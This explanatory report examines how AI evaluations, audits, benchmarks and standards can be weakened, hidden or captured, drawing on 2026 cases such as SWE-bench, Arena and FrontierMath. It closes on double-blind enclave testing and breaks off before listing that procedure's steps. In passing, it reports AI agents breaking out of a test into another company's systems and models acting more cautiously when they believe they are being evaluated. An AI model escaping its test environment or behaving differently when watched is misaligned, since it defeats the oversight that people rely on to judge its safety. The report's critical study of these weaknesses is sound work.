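# Institutional safeguards for the integrity of AI evaluation and audit standards

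## What are AI evaluations, audits and standards, and how can they be weakened, hidden or captured?

An AI evaluation is a test or investigation of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Researchers typically give the model questions or staged situations and study its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure a skill, such as finding flaws in computer networks. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying to a user or doing things nobody asked it to do. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which requests it should refuse.

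A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A standard is a written rule for what developers must test, how they must test it, and what counts as adequate. An audit is an outsider's check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the auditing of frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the most capable level) into two activities. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses something, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it.

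An evaluation produces a finding, such as "the model broke into 7 of 50 practice networks", but judging whether 7 is too many requires a standard. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an effective external audit must end in a verdict, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

### Who does the checking

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the conventional classification. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or a firm the customer hires, audits the seller, typically to check that it kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is engaged to do the work, as when Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead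 counts any contractor the developer hires as second-party, and only an organisation with no contractual tie to the developer as third-party. Under that definition, the Facebook assessment would be a second-party audit.

The disagreement matters because developers usually grant outsiders deep access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. People in the field call these outsiders third-party evaluators, a label that indicates they are outside the company but not who chose them, who paid them or who may edit their findings. The alternatives also have drawbacks. A developer's staff can see everything but have reason to want a good result, while a group with no ties to the developer often sees only the public product. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still happens inside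 the companies.

Several parties besides developers and evaluators are involved. Standards bodies and government agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draft rules. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models themselves. Legislators decide whether any of these rules or tests are compulsory. Insurers need figures on risk before they can price a policy, and some exclude AI-related harm altogether because they lack those figures, according to Brundage and colleagues.

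### One model, from standard to release

Suppose a company called Calder has trained a model called Orrin and wants to sell it to the public, but Orrin might be able to break into computer networks.

A check can fail in three ways at every stage. People weaken it when they change what it requires. They hide it when they keep the rule, the method or the result from those who need to see it. They capture it when they steer the rule, the test or the overseer toward the interests of the company being examined. Capture concerns who decides, and it often leads to the other two. All three can happen without bad faith.

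First a committee writes the standard. Its draft permits public release if Orrin breaks into fewer than 5 of 50 practice networks; at 5 or more, Calder must first let an outsider test its safeguards. The committee could weaken the standard by raising the limit from 5 to 15. Less visibly, it could narrow the scope to public releases, so that a version running inside Calder needs no test. Scope also matters in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", a narrow category centered on death, injury and catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks through software tools) broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that this breach did not trigger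 the duty to report.

A standards body can hide a rule by selling the text at a high price, and a government can do so by classifying the limit. Outsiders then can't judge whether Orrin met it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) had to limit one finding about new draft standards to "those we could read". Capture can happen when a standards committee lacks expertise. Calder's engineers know Orrin better than anyone, so the committee will want them as members and may adopt the test they already run. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, observe that those who create and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting its evaluations.

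Someone then has to choose the 50 networks. Companies usually want a high benchmark score, but Calder wants a low one here, so it could weaken the test by making it unrealistically hard, with defences that few real hospitals could afford. Orrin would fail, and Calder could present the failure as evidence that the model is harmless. Readers make the reverse mistake too. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes people who see a model solve mathematics olympiad problems and conclude that it reasons like a human expert. Calder could hide a convenient choice by trying three sets of networks and reporting only the one with the lowest score. It could capture the choice by selecting the evaluator, which has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be invited back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator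 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they watch their words because they hope the companies will let them in again.

Small choices in how a test is run can change its result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts prompt formats, the model's settings and the surrounding software as part of what a test measures. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose Orrin has an 8% chance of breaking into any given network on one try, and the tries are independent. With one try per network, it will break into about 4 of the 50 and pass. With ten tries, which a real intruder could make, its chance of breaking into a given network at least once is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and it will break into about 28.

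Shortening the test weakens it in a similar way. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release. It received four and narrowed its assessment. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, NPR reports.

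Calder could hide problems at this stage by deleting all logs except those of clean runs. A company can also capture the assessment by controlling what the tester has access to. OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessing team and chooses which staff the team may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the approved list, and that no standards yet exist for such arrangements.

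Developers usually report results in a "system card", a document published with a new model. Calder can weaken its card by averaging the hacking result with results for many other risks, or by writing "low risk" where the tester wrote "7 of 50". It can hide the result by leaving it out. If an outsider ran the test, Calder can capture the report by reserving the right to approve its text. Raji and colleagues cite an audit that the consultancy ORCAA performed for HireVue, a seller of hiring software, as an example of how a company that controls what the public sees of an audit can distort the reporting. They also describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while legal and ethical objections to its collection of face images went unanswered.

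The last step is deciding whether to release Orrin, which scored 7, over the limit. The decision would be weak if Calder relied on new safeguards that nobody has tried to defeat. It would be hidden if Calder postponed the public launch but quietly used Orrin internally. It would be captured if the executive responsible for sales also decided whether the safety evidence was sufficient. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

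### Auditability and accountability

Whether outsiders can catch any of this depends on auditability, which means that the evidence for a check exists and the checker can get it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from two ideas that people often confuse with it: transparency, the availability of information about a system, and explainability, the degree to which humans can understand how the system works and reaches its decisions. A system can do poorly on both and still be auditable if its developer kept records of data, tests and changes and an independent party can examine them. One obstacle is that developers regard documentation as slow and optional, so they never create the records.

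The claim being examined must also be checkable. Zhao considers a claim about an AI agent auditable when four things are fixed before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, which records can be obtained and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails this test. So does "A person approves every external email", which is more specific but names no policy, period or record. In a constructed example, Zhao narrows the second claim to the emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, each of which needed a permission that a person had approved beforehand. The auditor compares the agent's log with two records that the agent does not write, one from the server that issues permissions and one from the mail gateway.

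One unapproved email contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every email and that every email complied. If a necessary record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable". Digital signatures do not fill this gap, because they show that nobody altered the entries but not that every event was recorded. Checking Calder's statement "we tested Orrin for hacking before release" likewise requires knowing which version was tested, on which networks, with how many tries, and whose logs recorded the tests.

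*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a similar aim for AI agents: authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. A large volume of records will not achieve this by itself. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He says an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can give.

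Accountability concerns the people who made the rule. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, holds that this relationship exists only when five elements are all present: actor, forum, standards, process and implications.

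For the committee that moved Orrin's limit from 5 to 15, that means asking whether anyone has to put their name to the change and explain it, whether they must explain it to a parliament, a regulator, a court or only the committee's own members, and whether that body could reverse the change. A committee with secret minutes fails the first question. One that publishes everything but answers to nobody fails the last, as in the SecureBio case. Readers got a public account of the shortfall against AEF-1, but no law required outside evaluation or set its extent, so nobody could compel OpenAI to grant more days.

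### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Lawmakers had discussed AI testing for years before 2026, when AI agents under test attacked business and government websites. The heads of leading AI companies then promised to admit independent evaluators. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that would assess AI systems, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge of outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

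All these plans depend on a small profession. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Demand for audits had also grown faster than agreement on what a rigorous one involves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed in September by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, proposed at least a minimum standard.

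### Reasons to limit outside checking

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary access through a paid interface to infer characteristics of a model, extract training data and train cheaper imitations. Deeper access exposes more. A full account of how Orrin broke into a network would also show intruders how to do the same. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much more auditing, accept that many details should stay confidential. They want auditors because auditors can read what the public should not and publish a conclusion. It is therefore easier to justify keeping a method secret than hiding the fact that a model failed.

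Deeper audits also take more time and money, and if only some developers pay for them, those developers fall behind. Governments would pay too. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, estimates that a public auditing body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees, though it calls this a rough first approximation. Legal requirements can also backfire. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations facing them tend to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan argues instead that strong legal requirements prevent testing for show. Both could be right, since much depends on how precisely a law describes an adequate test.

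That precision is hard to supply because the science is young. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) call current evaluation practice "strikingly thin". Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that fixed benchmarks often fail to measure what people take them to measure, and that tests devised case by case rarely scale. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser (2026) adds Goodhart's law from economics: once a measure becomes a target, people optimise the measure and lose sight of the goal behind it.

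AI makes this worse because some models can recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026), one of OpenAI's four assessors, warns that a model capable of deception could behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who models believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI-company staff.

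Evaluation is still useful. Testing by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals, but he also said that results are very hard to generalize beyond the test settings. This uncertainty helps a developer that wants an easy pass. As long as nobody can say how many tries or days a proper test of Orrin needs, a deliberately weak test can produce the same system card as an honest wrong guess.

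## How do benchmark scores become misleading, and which rules prevent it?

A benchmark score can measure something other than the skill people take it for. Benchmarks should still be easier to trust than most evaluations, because their tasks and scoring rules are fixed and anyone who runs one on the same model should get about the same score. But developers have little reason to look for errors in their favour, since high scores help them win customers and sometimes engineers, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026).

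### Training on the test questions

Developers train language models on large collections of public text, which often contain the questions and answers of published benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems of the same kind, even if its developers didn't mean to cheat.

Benchmark scores can become misleading when models have already seen the answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each of its 500 tasks, drawn from 12 public software projects, gives the model a description of a fault and the code as it stood before a person repaired it. The model writes its own repair, which hidden tests check, but the human repairs are public. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5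 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all recall the human repair, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID.

This proves exposure, but not how much the exposure raised scores. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen, though it gave no corrected scores. The problem also occurs in other fields. MINT Research cites work by Xu and colleagues, who examined 31 models and found "substantial instances" of misuse of mathematics benchmarks.

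The usual defence is for the benchmark's owner to withhold a reserve set of test questions so that developers cannot train on them. MLCommons, an industry consortium, administers its safety benchmark AILuminate privately and keeps reserve prompts to replace exposed ones. Someone has to keep writing new questions, and each test exposes some of the existing ones, because an evaluator who runs a model through its developer's paid interface sends the developer the questions in readable form, unless the test takes place inside a secure enclave (a protected part of a computer that hides its data from the machine's owner).

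Public benchmarks have weaker protection. Their owners can put passwords on the files or add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and filter them out of training data. The string works only if developers do the filtering. A model with tools may also look up an answer during the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many companies' models, says in *SWE-bench Verified* that it prevents this by cutting off network access and deleting the part of each project's history that follows the bug report, which contains the human fix.

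A more radical solution is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI tests models on open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. By late October 2026, 17 of them had solutions, and Epoch checked that every model's training data ended before the first of these appeared. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The method suits mathematics, where software can check a proof, but it would be much harder to apply to a question such as whether a model gives safe medical advice.

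### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under code names.

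Meta had 27 private variants on the Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, while Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. Including the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks, Meta had 43. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only the best. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

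Suppose all 27 variants were equally good, with a true rating of R. Each measured rating is R plus a random error, because only a limited number of visitors voted. The typical size of that error is the standard error, s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single rating has a 2.28% chance of landing more than 2s above R. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be R + 2.0s, so the company gains two standard errors without having built a better model. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants. It is about 0.85s for the best of 3, 1.5s for the best of 10 and 2.25s for the best of 50.

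An experiment by Singh and colleagues can be used to estimate how many points picking the best of several variants adds to a score. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard error s is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so even a 17-point difference can move a model several places.

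LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that picks the highest of many scores benefits from noise. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model. By the arithmetic above, a gain of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5, which more votes per variant would explain, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they appear to.

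LMArena disagrees more with Singh and colleagues about their simulation, which drew variants of differing quality. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which cannot both be right for the same set-up. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, a number the researchers chose. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much Meta gained.

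Real variants differ, however, so a company can also pick the version that Arena visitors prefer. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097. Fresh votes would not remove this advantage. LMArena considers such selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will tune models to the Arena's visitors at the expense of general quality. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received under 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI model, so the figure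 does not carry over to human votes. The size of the effect may not carry over, but the experiment shows that Arena data can raise one score without much general improvement.

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. Arena's rules, as updated in April 2026, adopt some of them:

- Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. The researchers had found that it had quietly dropped 205 of 243 models while officially listing 47.
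- It marks the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. LMArena had originally promised this only for companies that tested more than ten variants at once.
- A company that previews a model on the site before release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. This addresses an accusation from 2025, when reports said Meta had published Llama 4 scores from an internal version. Meta denied it, but Forlini recalls that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

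Singh and colleagues' main recommendation was that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, but Arena has not done so. Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before it has a stable rating. Publishing every score would leave them with less secrecy about unreleased products. Singh and colleagues also suggested a cap, for example three variants at a time. A cap would be easier to accept, but the best of three still scores 0.85s too high, and a company could test three more the following month.

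Registering test plans in advance would make missing scores visible. Before the test, a developer would file the model and settings it will submit, how many attempts it will make and which result it will report, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Arena has a similar rule for models already on sale. Once a test begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. It has no such rule for unreleased models, where selection happens. Filing a plan would take little work, but developers would have to settle their plans earlier than they do now. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the model version, its settings and the grading typically still change in the last days before a launch.

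### Funders who can see the answers

Good test questions are expensive, and AI companies are among the most likely buyers. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. The hardest problems can take a specialist several days. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for models such as GPT-4, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

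Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

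OpenAI's access to the answers does not prove that it used them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that the company had reported o3's result accurately. But The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems that Epoch was still preparing. So even if the score was legitimate, nobody outside OpenAI could show that it was.

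Epoch then set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This is weaker than a true reserve set, because a company with the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them, but it makes misuse more laborious. Epoch also promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the start. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch's current benchmark page, says that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it.

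Disclosure is the easiest of these rules to adopt, and its main drawback is that some sponsors may object. It lets readers know whose scores to treat with more caution, but it doesn't change who can see the answers. Withholding solutions does limit access, but a sponsor may pay less for problems it cannot fully use.

### Tests that reject correct answers

To make SWE-bench Verified reliable, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and kept 500. In 2026 it audited 138 of those that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description did not specify. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%,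 the tests checked for features that the description left out.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If a model could pass none of them without inside knowledge, the highest score it could reach without that knowledge would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, remembering the answers becomes one of the few ways to improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the model recalled in its written reasoning which later version of the software had introduced a feature that the hidden tests required.

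OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good answers but unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. OpenAI also competes on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it was auditing. However, Epoch AI broadly agrees with OpenAI. It earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, this time of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review labeled 200 tasks broken, and the engineers labeled 249 broken.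 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

These figures imply errors in both directions. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be sound solutions that happened to match an overly strict test. Others may come from memorized solutions, or from tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. The engineers found that weak tests were the most common fault, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure.

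FrontierMath had similar trouble with its answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, so the original scores had understated the models' ability. The same kind of error could be dangerous when a company uses a low score as evidence that a model is harmless.

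Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, since outsiders cannot correct questions they cannot see. Epoch has published only twelve of the problems. Yet SWE-bench Verified was public and still had serious faults 18 months after its release. Paid, systematic reviews uncovered the errors in all three benchmarks, with AI doing part of the work in at least two. OpenAI notes that better models have made such reviews much easier.

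Once a benchmark's owner finds errors, it needs rules for issuing new versions and retiring the benchmark. Epoch publishes a dated changelog for FrontierMath and keeps the old version available. When it upgraded the software for its SWE-bench Verified runs in February 2026, it gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and hid older results from its default chart. Readers can then tell whether a model improved or the test changed. But this requires repeated testing and breaks the historical record. Retiring a benchmark is a bigger loss, because developers may rely on it for safety decisions. Under its safety framework, OpenAI tracks models' ability to do software engineering on their own, and for a time in 2026 the company had rejected both of the main public tests for it.

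### The software around the model

Testing a model requires a harness, the software that gives it tasks and tools and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize foundation, shows how much the harness can affect scores. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores higher if it needs fewer actions relative to human players.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this disadvantaged its models. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. When the record of play grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, as it does in its own products.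 GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run (here to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
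|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did far better at the lowest effort in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by OpenAI, than at the highest effort in the standard harness. Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms and the adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. In a safety test of whether Orrin could help an intruder, the evaluator should use the best harness an intruder could plausibly build, because a poor one would make the model look safer than it is.

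Benchmark scores become misleading when people compare results from different harnesses. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW made this mistake in its own coverage. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

ARC Prize has since promised to report both results, clearly labelled. It also ran the tests itself. Such independent reruns are the most direct check on a developer's choices, but they are expensive. The twelve runs in the table cost about $358,500 for one model on one benchmark.

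A developer can also choose among settings after seeing the results. OpenAI's draft announcement listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort run. The published post listed 99.99%, close to ARC Prize's 99.9% for high effort. According to a note on the post, scores were "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best effort setting is the best-of-27 problem on a smaller scale, though here it raised the score by little more than a percentage point.

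Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that other numbers had changed since it was first published. The score of Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. That tier has 41 unpublished problems, so the scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Because the test is so small, a difference of four problems looks like a large drop in performance. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, went from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might restore the lower score because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that the company does not sell. The lower score describes what customers can buy, but the higher one is more useful for judging the risk inside the company.

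OpenAI told Forlini that evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. Chen was not surprised by the revisions, but he wants companies to say what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. Epoch already does this in the changelogs for its benchmarks. A company would need to add only a few lines to its launch post, but the rule is still just a proposal.

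### Capability gains presented as safety

A benchmark's name can be misleading even if its questions are secret, its answers are correct and its harness is well documented. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure anything beyond general ability. They combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary capability tests into one number per model, using the statistical component that explained the most variation, and calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that number. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with this number and also rose with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher "safety" score as progress in safety.

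A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful, because a model that knows more may give fewer false answers, and users benefit whatever the cause. But the developer should not credit its safety team with an improvement that came from scale, especially when the same increase in ability could make the model more useful to an intruder. The remedy is to publish each safety benchmark's correlation with general ability and to favour tests on which a model can improve without becoming more capable overall. Measuring the correlation requires running many models on both safety and general-ability tests, and repeating this as models change, because a correlation among 2024's models may not hold for later ones.

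Some measures appear to change independently of each other. Astra and its predecessor both scored 61 on the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to TNW. But on the firm's knowledge test, the rate of hallucination (confident false answers) fell from 92% to 51%. One pair of models cannot establish a pattern, and Astra improved on other capability tests.

OpenAI's own hallucination figures are harder to interpret. The rate in its launch post changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card does not give the number of questions in that test. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate the standard error to tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is larger than chance would explain.

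## Can a model be tested without the developer seeing the questions?

An evaluator who tests a proprietary model through its developer's interface reveals the questions to the developer, even those from a reserve set. The developer can promise in a contract not to store them, but the evaluator can't check, and a stored question may end up in training data by accident. Running the model on the evaluator's machines would solve this problem, but the evaluator would need the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, and the code for running them. With both, the evaluator would have a working copy of the model.

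Developers guard their weights closely. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and noted growing concern that stolen weights could threaten national security. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form so that the developer would not see the benchmark's questions.

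On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test designed to avoid both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the test as double-blind because the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI is a non-profit that Brundage heads and that takes no cash from frontier developers. MLCommons supplied AVERI's questions. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program that coordinated the exchange.

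### How an enclave keeps two secrets

The test took place in a secure enclave on Google's cloud service. Enclaves exist because people who rent computers from a cloud company worry that the company could read their data, or that it could run a different program from the one they requested and send back false results.

The chip's manufacturer addresses the first worry with encryption. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the chip, which destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who opened the machine and read the enclave's memory would find only scrambled data.

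Attestation lets a user check what software a machine is running before sending it data. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers built in by the manufacturer, which also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed report must also contain a fresh random number supplied by the user, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The user sends data only if every hash matches the expected one.

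A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does, so users also need the source code and a way to build it that produces the same hash. They can't check the lowest layers this way, because chip makers such as Intel and AMD keep that code closed. Users have to trust the chip maker for those layers, and trust that it won't conspire with the cloud company.

These measures protect one user from a cloud company, but an AI evaluation has two users who want to keep secrets from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and each enter a balance. The enclave reports who has more and deletes the balances.

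In an AI evaluation, both sides may also want to keep their code secret. The code that runs a model can reveal how the developer built it, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading method. Under the design by Trask and colleagues, each side may hide parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve code it cannot read, because that code cannot leak the questions.

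The full procedure has seven steps:

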